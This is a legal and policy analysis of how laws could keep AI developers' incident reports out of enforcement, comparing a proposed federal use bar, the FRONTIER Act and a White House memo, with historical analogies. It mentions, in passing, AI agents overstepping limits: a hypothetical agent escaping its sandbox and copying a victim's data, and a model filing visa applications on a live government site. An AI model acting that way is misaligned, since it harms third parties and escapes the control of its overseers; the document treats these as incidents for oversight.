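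The Danish results are a weaker guide to what companies would do. Denmark protected individuals, who could lose their licences and whose own lives sometimes depended on the lessons from reports. Unlike a controller who reports a mistake, Tarn would have to pay for the repair, the delay to its model and Colby's losses. The EPA's policy did address companies, but it excluded violations that caused serious harm, so it offers no evidence about incidents as serious as those the AI laws cover.

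Developers also decide what to monitor. Radar records a near miss between aircraft whether or not anyone reports it, and environmental inspectors can visit a factory. An AI developer holds most of the traces of an incident, and its reporting deadline starts only when it notices something. In the worked example with a discounted fine, Tarn pays $7 million if it discovers the break-in and reports it, but loses $3 million on average if it never notices. Even a company that intends to obey the law therefore loses $4 million more on average by noticing the break-in, which gives it a reason not to build a better monitor.

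This is a stronger argument for a use bar than the hope of persuading dishonest companies to confess. Under the bar that binds both the state and Colby, Tarn's expected loss is $3 million whether or not it looks, so it no longer gains by staying ignorant. But it gains nothing by looking except the chance to limit the damage. The EPA gave companies a reason to look by reserving its full discount for those that audited systematically. In earlier work, Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed cutting a company's fine to the extent that its own investigation had helped the regulator detect the violation, whether or not the company had volunteered it.

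The events of summer 2026 suggest that the chance of discovery also affects whether AI developers disclose incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents after OpenAI did, although no legislature had offered them new protection in the meantime. But reporters, investigators and possible victims had started looking for such incidents. This is a single episode, and the companies might also have found it easier to admit a failure after a competitor had admitted a similar one.

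It will be hard to tell whether any protection for AI reports works. Toffel and Short had thousands of plants to compare, and Denmark received more than 300 reports a month. A state AI office may receive a handful a year from perhaps a dozen companies, and a rise from two to five could mean better reporting, worse safety or chance. The office could learn more from incidents that come to light through victims, employees or outside evaluators. It could check whether the developer had already reported each one, and whether the report included the fact that turned out to matter most, which in Tarn's case is the engineer's email.

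## Proposals to protect AI incident reports

No American law yet stops a government from using an AI developer's incident report against the developer. Companies still largely choose what to disclose, and when, after an AI system breaks out (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). Two bills in Congress and a White House memo propose very different rules.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their Republican sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills of their own once they take control of Congress, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The texts still matter because drafters usually start from earlier bills.

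### Moran's use bar

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June. It would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which developers and models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have to report an event within seven days of when they knew of it or reasonably believed it had happened.

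The bill requires reports of many more kinds of events than the state laws do. These include attempts by a model to deceive its operators, get round safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems, even if nobody is hurt, and near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm. Tarn would have to report the break-in at Colby and describe it in detail, including any known vulnerability, safeguard failure or "other relevant causal or contextual information". The engineer's email probably fits that phrase. If Tarn left it out, the penalty could reach $2 million for each day the violation continued.

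In return, the bill bars the use of the report in two ways. Nobody may obtain it in discovery, offer it in evidence or otherwise use it in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that filed it. The same goes for papers that the developer wrote solely to prepare it. Separately, no federal, state or local government may use the information in it to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The bill then makes three exceptions:

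- Federal agencies may use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
- The government may use it to enforce the reporting duty itself.
- Anyone may still establish the developer's liability with information obtained independently of the report.

The bill's text does not mention evidence that investigators find by following up a report, but it seems to protect Tarn from the use of such evidence. An attorney general who reads about the email in the report, demands it and then sues has used the report to bring an enforcement action. The exception for independent information would not help the state, since the report led the attorney general to the email. The state would reply that the email came from Tarn's files, where an ordinary request would have found it. The bill does not specify who has to prove where the evidence came from, and that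 could decide a close case.

Colby could get the email more easily, because the clause on leads binds only governments and the email is not a paper that Tarn wrote for its report. Colby's lawyers have never seen the report, so if they asked for every message about the sandbox, they would obtain the email independently of it.

An attorney general who already suspects a break-in can likewise subpoena Tarn and get the same facts without the report. Moran's bill would not have kept OpenAI's admissions out of the California complaint, because OpenAI made them directly to the attorney general's office. The bar would mostly protect reports of incidents that nobody else has noticed, which are also the reports a government most needs.

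### How the bill differs from the cybersecurity law

Moran's bill borrows from CIRCIA, the 2022 law on cyberattack reports, but changes it in developers' favour. It leaves out CIRCIA's exception for prosecuting crimes, so prosecutors could not use a developer's report against that developer. It also drops the word "solely", which limits CIRCIA's protection to information obtained only through a report, and relies instead on an exception for information obtained independently.

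The bar in Moran's bill is narrower than CIRCIA's in one respect, because it keeps a report out only of cases against the developer that filed it, while CIRCIA keeps a report out of every court case. Under Moran's bill, shareholders who sued Tarn's directors for ignoring a warning could demand the report from Tarn, as could customers who sued the maker of the sandbox. They could quote it in open court but not use it against Tarn.

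When the secretary shares a report, the restrictions still protect only the developer. The bill allows sharing with other agencies, including the intelligence services and law enforcement, and binds whoever receives the report to the same restrictions. The FBI could therefore read Tarn's report and use it against the head of security, but could not use it to bring a case against Tarn. The European aviation rules, by contrast, give staff more protection than the airline.

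The bill defines an agency as federal administrative law does, which leaves out state governments. The secretary would therefore have no stated power to send Tarn's report to the attorney general of Illinois, and no state could rely on the exception for preventing risks. Read broadly, that exception could undo much of the bar. An order to keep the sandbox offline until Tarn repairs it clearly prevents a risk, but a regulator could argue that a fine does too, by deterring other developers. A court would probably reject that argument, because the bar would then forbid nothing.

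Moran's bill has a gap that looks accidental. American laws that restrict the use of compelled statements usually make an exception for lies, as the oil-spill law and the immunity statute do. Moran's bill lets the government use a false report to impose the bill's own civil penalty. Read literally, though, it does not let prosecutors use the report to charge the developer under the general federal law against false statements, because that would be a criminal case against the developer.

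The other gap would probably make the bill ineffective in practice. The bill leaves the state reporting laws in force and protects only what a developer submits under the federal law. In Illinois, Tarn's state report would reach the attorney general within 72 hours, up to four days before the federal report was due. The attorney general could still use the state report as current law allows.

### The FRONTIER Act

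The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would largely replace the states' reporting duties with a federal one, but it contains no bar on using the reports in enforcement.

Its four kinds of critical safety incident resemble those in the Illinois Act, except that theft of model weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face hack would almost certainly have qualified, and Tarn could hardly argue that it need not report. Tarn would have 72 hours to notify a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, Tarn would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

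Section 4 of the bill requires the under secretary to set up a confidential channel and to show reports only to staff with a specific need to know. It also allows any state attorney general to opt in and receive the reports, without requiring the attorneys general to limit access in the same way. Regulations would cover the secure transmission of reports, but the bill does not restrict what a state does with them afterwards.

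The remaining sections do not fill the gap. The only exemption they add to the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law, covers assessments by independent verifiers, the licensed auditors that the largest developers would have to hire. An agency would have to justify keeping an incident report secret under the law's general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. The state laws give developers more certainty.

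Obernolte's bill protects the verifiers but offers developers no benefit for candour. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A verifier would also keep its licence after such a failure if it had reported the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice.

An attorney general who opts in may also sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. In the worked example, Tarn would report without protection only if the penalty for not reporting reached $60 million, which would take 60 days at the maximum of $1 million a day.

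But the daily rate also applies to a developer that breaks its published safety framework. If Tarn had promised to fix known sandbox flaws promptly, three months of inaction could add about $90 million to its fines, and its report would be the best evidence of the breach. Reporting would then cost $105 million instead of $15 million. To match that, the penalty for not reporting would have to reach $420 million, which would take more than a year of daily fines. Courts rarely impose the maximum, so the actual fines would be smaller, but their ratio would be much the same.

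Section 9 would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers over incident reporting. The bill does not define "new", so a court might have to decide whether a 2025 California law counts. States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. California could therefore bring the same unfair-competition and nuisance claims it brought against OpenAI, with access to a federal incident report.

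### The White House's safe harbour

The executive branch took a harder line before it began offering leniency. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice copy of the form failed to load (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force, responded that developers must disclose such incidents and repair any harm. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalties (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

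No federal statute backed the demand. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reported that the administration was relying on legal liability to enforce AI safety. Companies that expect to be sued have reason to disclose little.

The task force met again on 12 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website, reported that officials had urged agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, for at least 12 months. In the Reuters story that The Express Tribune carried, the leniency was for victims of cyberattacks. The task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Reuters reported separately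 that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process, had described progress on national standards for AI developers.

The Reuters version is more reliable because it quotes the administration's statement, while Emergent's article gives the wrong date for the meeting. It also fits better with what followed. On 7 December the White House told regulators to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity incidents and encourage companies to share information voluntarily (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*).

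Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, citing Bloomberg, reports that agencies have a year to act and should propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies must still fix the flaws they report. 정 (2026), in *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, a South Korean summary of Bloomberg's report, adds that the memo covers individuals.

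The memo instructs federal agencies to conduct reviews and make proposals, but does not itself grant anyone leniency. An agency could adopt a leniency policy, like the EPA's reduced penalties for companies that disclose pollution, but a later administration could withdraw it. A memo cannot bind state attorneys general, stop Colby from suing or override a statute that requires a penalty.

The memo was written for victims like Colby. Tarn's report qualifies only if no law required it, and the break-in may well have fallen below the state laws' reporting thresholds. Oddly, a company whose incident was too minor for the state laws might get leniency from federal regulators, while a company that had to report would get nothing from the memo.

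| | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act | White House memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must Tarn report the break-in? | Yes | Yes | No |
| An attorney general uses the report to fine Tarn for the incident | Barred | Allowed | States unaffected |
| An attorney general uses the report to find the engineer's email | Probably barred | Allowed | States unaffected |
| A federal prosecutor uses the report against the head of security | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on later policy |
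| Colby demands Tarn's copy in its lawsuit | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |

### A trial run

The research institute GovAI proposes that governments pilot safe harbours before committing to them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* starts from the view that existing rules do not reliably reveal incidents or lead to independent investigations. The public learned of the recent incidents from outside researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face hack, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation.

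A pilot lets a government correct a badly drafted protection before companies come to depend on it. Tarn would want its report to stay protected after the pilot ends, just as protection under the 2015 cybersecurity law continues whenever the law lapses.

With so few incidents to study, a pilot would be better at showing whether reports are candid than whether protection produces more of them.

### The objections

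One objection is that a guilty company could put incriminating evidence in its report to keep it from being used against the company. Something similar has happened. In 1904 the federal Commissioner of Corporations, James Garfield, questioned Chicago's biggest meat packers for a study of the beef industry. Prosecutors later charged them with conspiring to restrain trade. The individual defendants claimed immunity because of what they had told Garfield, and in 1906 a federal judge agreed, in what became known as an "immunity bath". The companies still had to stand trial. Within months Congress limited the immunity to people who testified under oath in answer to a subpoena.

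The packers' immunity covered the whole matter, but a use bar covers only the report and perhaps evidence derived from it. Tarn could put every damaging fact in its report, and Colby's server records would still be admissible. The danger returns if the law makes the state prove that each piece of evidence came from a source other than the report, because a company could then file a very long report and challenge all later evidence. Moran's bill would be open to this because it requires detailed reports and does not specify who bears the burden of proof.

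Victims might also lose evidence. Supporters of a use bar can answer, as the US Supreme Court did in the case about road surveys, that claimants are no worse off than if nobody had written the report. That is a good answer for Colby, which knows that someone broke in, but a poor one for a victim who never learns whose agent was responsible. Neither bill requires a developer to tell the people its model has harmed.

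Such a duty would be fair, but it would discourage reporting. Once Colby knows that Tarn was responsible, reporting costs Tarn $7 million in the worked example, even if the report stays out of court. The penalty for silence would have to rise to $20 million before reporting became cheaper for Tarn. At Moran's maximum of $2 million a day, the penalty would reach that in ten days. A legislature can therefore inform victims and still obtain reports, but only if it punishes silence heavily and regularly.

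Protection can also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents, particularly when a company would have reported anyway. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications without any promise of leniency. The objection is therefore strongest when the incident would soon have come out, and weakest when the developer has all the evidence. Drafters can also preserve some of the incentive by barring penalties but still allowing orders to fix the problem, as Moran's exception for preventing risks probably does.

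Critics of secrecy have a stronger case against these bills than against use bars in general. Moran's bill exempts reports from federal and state disclosure laws and requires the secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, but not the public. The FRONTIER Act provides only for an annual anonymised and aggregated summary, starting in 2028. A use bar makes secrecy less necessary. If nobody can use a report against Tarn in court, Tarn has less to lose from the publication of a version without names or exploitable details. NASA has long published the lessons of pilots' reports on that basis. Some facts would still have to be left out, because competitors and attackers would read whatever an agency published.

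### Drafting choices

If a bar protects only the company, the report can still be used against the person who wrote it. Under Moran's bill, Tarn's lawyers would want a full report, while the lawyer for the head of security, who is writing it, would want a vague one. Extending the protection to anyone who prepared the report or supplied information for it would remove that conflict. Prosecutors would lose little, since they could still use the email and the engineer's testimony.

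Drafters should state expressly whether protection extends to leads. Copying the clause on chemical releases, which covers leads, would protect companies too much, because their lawyers could connect almost any later evidence to the report. A better rule would protect the report and the papers written for it, and treat every record that existed beforehand as independent. The engineer's email would then be admissible even if an investigator learned of it from the report. Tarn's lawyers would rightly object that this takes away most of what they want, and the law would have to compensate with a reduced fine for companies that report. Alternatively, the law could protect leads but require the company to prove that the evidence came from its report, which would at least end the advantage of filing a very long report.

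Moran's bill protects a company that ignored warnings as fully as one that had bad luck. An exception for reckless conduct, like the one in European aviation law, might remove Tarn's protection. But any company with a record of an ignored warning would then see that reporting was unsafe, and those companies have the most to report. The report might also be the main evidence of recklessness, so the state would have to use the report to find out whether it was allowed to use it. A law could avoid this by requiring the state to prove recklessness with other evidence before it may use the report to strengthen its case.

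The penalty for late reporting should not discourage companies from reporting at all. If a company lost all protection on the eighth day, it would have every reason to stay silent once it had missed the deadline. A daily fine that stops when the company reports works better, provided that the company keeps its protection. But a company that reports only after the agency has opened an investigation should not be protected, since the agency then gains little from the report. Moran's provision for supplementary reports also helps by letting a developer send what it knows within the week and add the causes later. A company that deliberately lies in a report should lose all protection, including in a prosecution for the lie.

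A developer may also report an incident that turns out not to qualify. Tarn could not be sure that its case met the Illinois definition. If the bar covers only reports that the law required, an attorney general could argue that a cautious company's report was voluntary and therefore unprotected. Commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the liability provisions depend on the phrase "severe risk", which the framework does not define. It adds that, four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, nobody has settled which incidents companies must report under it. AI definitions are unlikely to be settled faster, so a bar should cover any report that a developer reasonably believes the law requires.

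A federal bar on using incident reports in enforcement would also have to address states that require reports of the same facts. Congress could preempt the state reporting requirements, as the FRONTIER Act would, or forbid states to use the reports they receive in enforcement.

Separating the office that receives reports from the office that brings cases would make most of these rules easier to enforce. Moran's bill partly does this. The Commerce Department would receive the reports and could fine companies for not filing, but other agencies would bring cases over the incident itself. The FRONTIER Act would give the reports to the attorneys general who sue. A compromise would let them see anonymised summaries but require a judge's order for the full report, as tax law does when a federal prosecutor wants a tax return.

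One drawback of separation is that an office that cannot punish anyone may also be slow to investigate. It could be given power to order repairs and bring in outside experts, so that reports lead to action. In Tarn's case, the attorney general would first hear of the break-in from Colby, and would begin investigating with Colby's server records and a subpoena for Tarn's emails about the sandbox.

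## What a promise of protection cannot reach

Suppose Congress followed all of that advice and passed a use bar that protected Tarn and its staff, covered leads, and bound the states as well as Colby. The bar would still protect only the report, restrain only the governments Congress can bind, and last only until a later Congress changed it.

### Other people know the facts

A use bar keeps a report out of evidence but doesn't stop people who saw the same events from testifying. Colby's server records show when the agent got in and what it copied. They don't show that Tarn had ignored a warning, but the engineer can testify to that. In the case about road surveys, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that, on one reading of Pierce County's brief, a police officer who had watched an accident could not testify about it once the roads department had collected the officer's written summary. The justices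 chose a narrower interpretation that doesn't bar such testimony.

Outside evaluators are another source of evidence. If Tarn had hired a firm to test its sandbox before the break-in, the firm's notes would fall outside a clause that covers only papers written for the incident report. A confidentiality agreement with the firm would not normally defeat a subpoena.

Even Tarn's own copy of the report needs express protection. In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961), the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's purchases of other companies and demanded its file copies of reports it had sent to the Census Bureau. The Bureau's form was marked confidential and stated that nobody could use it for "taxation, investigation or regulation". The U.S. Supreme Court still ordered the company to hand over the copies and to pay $100 for each day it had been in default. Justice Tom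 Clark wrote that the Census Act restrained only the officials who received the reports, and that assurances from the president and the Bureau could not extend it. The Solicitor General, the government's own advocate, had concluded that the copies should be protected.

Congress held hearings the next year on bills to reverse the result (House Committee on Post Office and Civil Service, *Confidentiality of Census Reports*, 1962). The amended Act makes a company's copy of its census report immune from legal process and bars its use as evidence without the company's consent. The state AI laws have no such clause, so Tarn is in the same position as St. Regis was.

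### State and federal governments

Until 1964 an American state could force a witness to talk, and federal prosecutors could use the answers. The rule changed because of an inquiry into a strike at the piers in Hoboken, New Jersey. The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor, a joint agency of New York and New Jersey, questioned several witnesses and gave them immunity under both states' laws. They still refused to answer because the immunity did not cover federal prosecution, and a court held them in contempt.

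In *Murphy*, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a witness should not be "whipsawed" between two governments. Since federal officials could no longer use the testimony, the witnesses had to answer. But the Court cancelled the contempt judgment because the witnesses had reasonably relied on a 1944 precedent that *Murphy* overruled.

*Murphy* would help Tarn's head of security if a state compelled them personally to make a statement. The company itself would have to rely on whatever protection a legislature wrote. If Illinois added a use bar to its AI law, the bar would restrain the Illinois attorney general but not the FBI or California. It also might not keep the report out of a federal trial, because federal judges generally apply federal rules of privilege in cases under federal law.

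Congress can do more. In *Adams v. Maryland* (1954), Maryland had convicted a man using his testimony to a Senate committee. A federal statute barred the use of such testimony in "any court", and the Supreme Court held that this included Maryland's. In *Guillen*, the Court later confirmed that Congress can keep safety data out of state courts in civil cases. But it declined to decide whether the Tenth Amendment, which reserves some powers to the states, prevents Congress from setting the evidence rules for a state-law claim in a state court. A state attorney general could still raise that argument against a federal use bar.

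The argument would probably fail if the report had been filed under a federal law. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress may not order state officials to run a federal programme, striking down a requirement that local police check gun buyers' backgrounds. But forbidding a state attorney general to use a federal report is a much smaller demand. In 2000 the Court unanimously upheld a law that restricts how states disclose drivers' personal details, even though the states had collected them.

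Reports filed under state AI laws are harder to shield. If Congress told Illinois not to use a report required by Illinois law, the state would object that Congress cannot give it orders. The Supreme Court held in a 2018 case about sports betting that a federal law overriding state law must regulate private parties, not states. Congress would therefore be safer giving developers a federal right not to be penalised based on a mandatory report, or replacing the state reporting duties. In either case, the state's attorney general could still sue under general state law using other evidence.

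### Governments abroad

Immunity granted in the United States does not prevent prosecution abroad. Aloyzas Balsys, who lived in New York, had told immigration officials in 1961 that he spent 1940 to 1944 in hiding in Lithuania. The Justice Department's unit for finding Nazi war criminals suspected that he had taken part in persecution and ordered him to testify. He gave his name and address but refused to answer anything else, fearing prosecution in Lithuania, Israel and Germany. The trial judge found that he faced a real danger of prosecution in Lithuania and Israel. US agreements with both countries required the Justice Department to give them his evidence.

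The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him in 1998 by seven votes to two. Justice David Souter reasoned that the privilege against self-incrimination concerns prosecution by governments that the privilege binds. He added that American courts cannot enforce immunity abroad, so if fear of a foreign trial justified silence, the government would lose testimony that it can now obtain by granting immunity. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, relied on the Constitution's words "any criminal case" and thought *Murphy* had already rejected the idea that the privilege covers only prosecutions by the questioning government.

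Souter left open one possible exception. A witness might have a claim if the United States and its allies had adopted similar criminal codes for international offences, and American officials were granting immunity to gather evidence for their allies. The United States and the EU have no common code of AI crimes, so this exception would not help Tarn's head of security.

The foreign risk is more direct for Tarn, because the EU does not need the American report. If the AI Act covers the incident, Tarn must notify the AI Office directly, and European law alone determines what the Office may do with that notice. The Commission could use it to fine Tarn even if Congress had promised protection. Congress could forbid American agencies to send their copy of the American report to Brussels unless the EU guaranteed the same protection, but the Commission would still have Tarn's notice.

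The European notice could also cause trouble in the United States, because Moran's bill protects only what a developer submits under it. Colby could ask an American court for Tarn's copy of its notice to the AI Office. The confidentiality article in the AI Act binds only the authorities and others who apply the Act, so it leaves much the same gap as the Census Act did before 1962. A well-drafted American bar would therefore also cover reports of the same incident to foreign governments.

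### The census in wartime

President William Howard Taft promised in a proclamation before the 1910 census that nobody could be "harmed in any way by furnishing the information required". During the First World War, officials used the answers to find and prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. President Woodrow Wilson's administration argued that Taft's proclamation lacked the force of law, according to *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009). Congress's confidentiality clause for that census covered businesses but not individuals.

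Congress extended the clause to individuals in 1929. Ten years later the FBI proposed opening census records to the intelligence agencies. The Census Bureau objected, and President Franklin Roosevelt agreed not to send the proposal to Congress. After the 1940 election the administration forced out the Bureau's director, William Lane Austin, who had organised the opposition. His successor, J. C. Capt, revived the plan within days of his confirmation.

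In March 1942 the Second War Powers Act allowed the Commerce Department to give other agencies any record "now or hereafter" in its possession for use in the war. This included answers people had given to the 1940 census, when the law still protected them. Three economic agencies alone made at least 31 requests for records between 9 May and 30 July.

The Census Bureau helped the army remove Japanese Americans on the West Coast to camps by supplying figures for small areas. The figures named nobody but showed officials which blocks to search, as former census director Kenneth Prewitt told LAist, a Los Angeles news site.

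The Bureau also released names. In August 1943 the Secret Service asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington, D.C., because of reported threats against the president (Los Angeles Times, 2007). Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that the Bureau supplied the information within seven days. Anderson and Seltzer, who found the documents, said the Bureau had broken no law because the 1942 Act permitted the disclosure (Fordham University). For decades, the Bureau's leaders had generally denied releasing anything about individuals.

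The wartime clause lapsed in 1947, which restored the 1929 rules, and the 1962 amendment strengthened them. A census employee who discloses someone's answers can now go to prison for up to five years. But these rules restrain officials who act without authority, and Capt's staff had authority. Congress could reopen the records with one sentence, as it did in 1942.

### A promise to young immigrants

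In 2012 the Obama administration created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which lets people who came to the United States illegally as children apply for work permits and temporary protection from deportation. Applicants had to give the government the evidence it would need to deport them. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) therefore said it would not proactively pass their information to immigration enforcement, except in matters such as fraud and public safety. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that USCIS had shared information in fewer than 900 cases by June 2021.

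The promise appeared in guidance that, by its own terms, created no rights and could be changed by the agency at any time without notice. The data was also hard to keep separate. ProPublica (2020) obtained internal emails showing that immigration officers could search databases that held the information, and that the Department of Homeland Security had decided not to tell Congress.

The first Trump administration tried to end DACA in 2017. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court blocked the attempt because of what the American Immigration Council (2021) calls "procedural defects". One defect was that the department had not considered people's reliance on the programme. All parties agreed that the department could end DACA, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials could decide that other concerns outweighed that reliance.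 The ruling gave DACA recipients more time and required the department to better explain any decision to end the programme, but it did not make the promise about their data permanent.

A 2022 regulation made the promise somewhat firmer, with exceptions for crime, fraud, national security and public safety. The DACA programme itself has since become less secure. The Department of Homeland Security told senators that DACA brings "no right or entitlement" to stay indefinitely, and in May 2026 USCIS guidance described this kind of protection as a limited and extraordinary use of discretion (Presidents' Alliance's *USCIS Policy Alert on Deferred Action and Possible Implications for DACA* (2026)).

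Immigration officers arrested 261 DACA recipients and deported 86 between 1 January and 19 November 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Noem says more than 250 DACA recipients arrested and dozens deported* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security said 241 of those arrested had criminal histories, but gave no details. Third Way, a Washington think tank, cites another official letter that puts deportations over the same period at 174. Neither count shows that officers found anyone through a DACA application. A Senate bill of July 2025 would write the promise into statute (Congress.wiki (2025)), but it has not passed.

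### Singapore's contact-tracing app

Singapore's government told the public that it would use data from TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact-tracing app, only if a user tested positive. On 4 January 2021, the Ministry of Home Affairs (2021) told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The police's general power to demand evidence covered any data, and the law had no exception for the app.

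Four days later the government acknowledged "our error" in not having said so (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021)). It then passed a law under an urgent procedure in early February. IT Security Guru (2021) attributes the law to public discontent. The law restricts personal data from the app and two related systems to contact tracing, but allows their use in investigating seven categories of serious offence (Smart Nation Singapore's *Key Legislative Amendments in COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) Act*). In September the home affairs ministry reported that the police had not used the data for investigations since February.

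The ministers who gave the original assurance may well have believed it, but they had overlooked a general law that applied to the data. An AI agency could easily make the same mistake by promising developers that it wanted reports only for learning, when a prosecutor could subpoena its files. The drafters of a use bar therefore need to expressly override general powers to demand evidence, as Congress did for the copies of census reports that companies keep.

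### Relying on an official's word

Reliance on a promise did protect three people in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Raley v. Ohio* (1959). They had refused to answer questions from a state commission on communism, whose chairman had told them, or led them to believe, that they could claim the privilege against self-incrimination. But an Ohio immunity statute had taken that privilege away, and the state convicted them for refusing. Justice William Brennan called this "the most indefensible sort of entrapment" and held that the convictions violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the law. The justices split four to four over a fourth witness, whom the chairman had ordered to give his address, so his conviction stood.

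*Raley* would help Tarn if an authorised official had told it that the break-in was not reportable and the state then fined it for not reporting. It is less useful if the state breaks a promise not to use a report. The Ohio witnesses' crime was doing exactly what the state had told them they could do. Tarn's offence would be the earlier break-in, or its failure to fix the flaw, and no official had approved either. Tarn would have to argue that using its report was itself unfair. That would be difficult, because the company in *St. Regis* relied on written assurances from the Bureau and the president and still lost.

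Prosecutors' promises carry more weight. In 2005 a Pennsylvania district attorney announced that he would not charge the entertainer Bill Cosby with sexual assault, and Cosby then testified in the accuser's civil lawsuit. A later district attorney charged him and used that testimony. Pennsylvania's highest court overturned the conviction in 2021 because Cosby had relied on the first prosecutor's decision. A developer with a written commitment from the prosecutor with jurisdiction would have a better claim than one that relied on an agency's website, although the commitment might not bind other prosecutors.

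Congress could probably expose reports already on file by repealing a use bar. The Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they did them, but it generally allows new rules about which evidence a court may hear, even in cases about old offences. Courts hesitate to read a statute as upsetting past arrangements unless the legislature says so clearly, and "now or hereafter" was clear enough in 1942. An individual compelled to speak by the state would still have constitutional protection against use of those statements in a criminal trial, but Tarn would not.

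A clause that keeps protecting old reports after the law ends, like the one in the 2015 cybersecurity law, would help. A later Congress could repeal that clause, but it would have to do so deliberately.

### Which promises last

| Form of promise | Who can withdraw it | What the filer can do if officials break it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | The agency, often without notice | Very little | The 2012 DACA promise |
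| Regulation | The agency, usually after public consultation | Ask a court to hold the agency to its rule | The FAA's rule on NASA reports |
| Statute | The legislature | Object when the government offers the report as evidence, if the statute bars use | Cyberattack reports |
| Statute with penalties and a right to sue | The legislature | Also claim damages, while officials risk prosecution | Tax returns |
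| Deletion | Nobody, once the data are gone | Nothing left to misuse | The name strips on NASA forms |

Any leniency that federal agencies offer under the White House memo will begin in the first row of the table unless they write it into regulations. A statute is much stronger, mainly because changing it requires a public vote. Penalties cannot replace a bar on using reports in enforcement, as the IRS's transfer of addresses to immigration officers showed. The best statute would combine such a bar with penalties and a right to sue, and would require the agency to tell the developer whenever it shared a report.

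Deletion is the only protection that a later government cannot undo. Statisticians understood this by the 1920s. When a congressional committee threatened to subpoena Ethelbert Stewart, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, for carmakers' confidential answers, he is said to have replied, "You do, and I'll burn them first."

Once an AI agency's engineers understood how Tarn's agent escaped, the agency could keep a description of the flaw and destroy the original report, including the reference to the engineer's email. Removing the names alone would not be enough, because only about a dozen companies might be filing, and readers could often guess which one it was. But without the report, the agency could not check Tarn's account against later evidence, and Colby might lose proof it needed. Keeping the report for a fixed period, long enough for the investigation and any repairs, would be a reasonable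 compromise. The email itself would remain on Tarn's servers and could still be subpoenaed.
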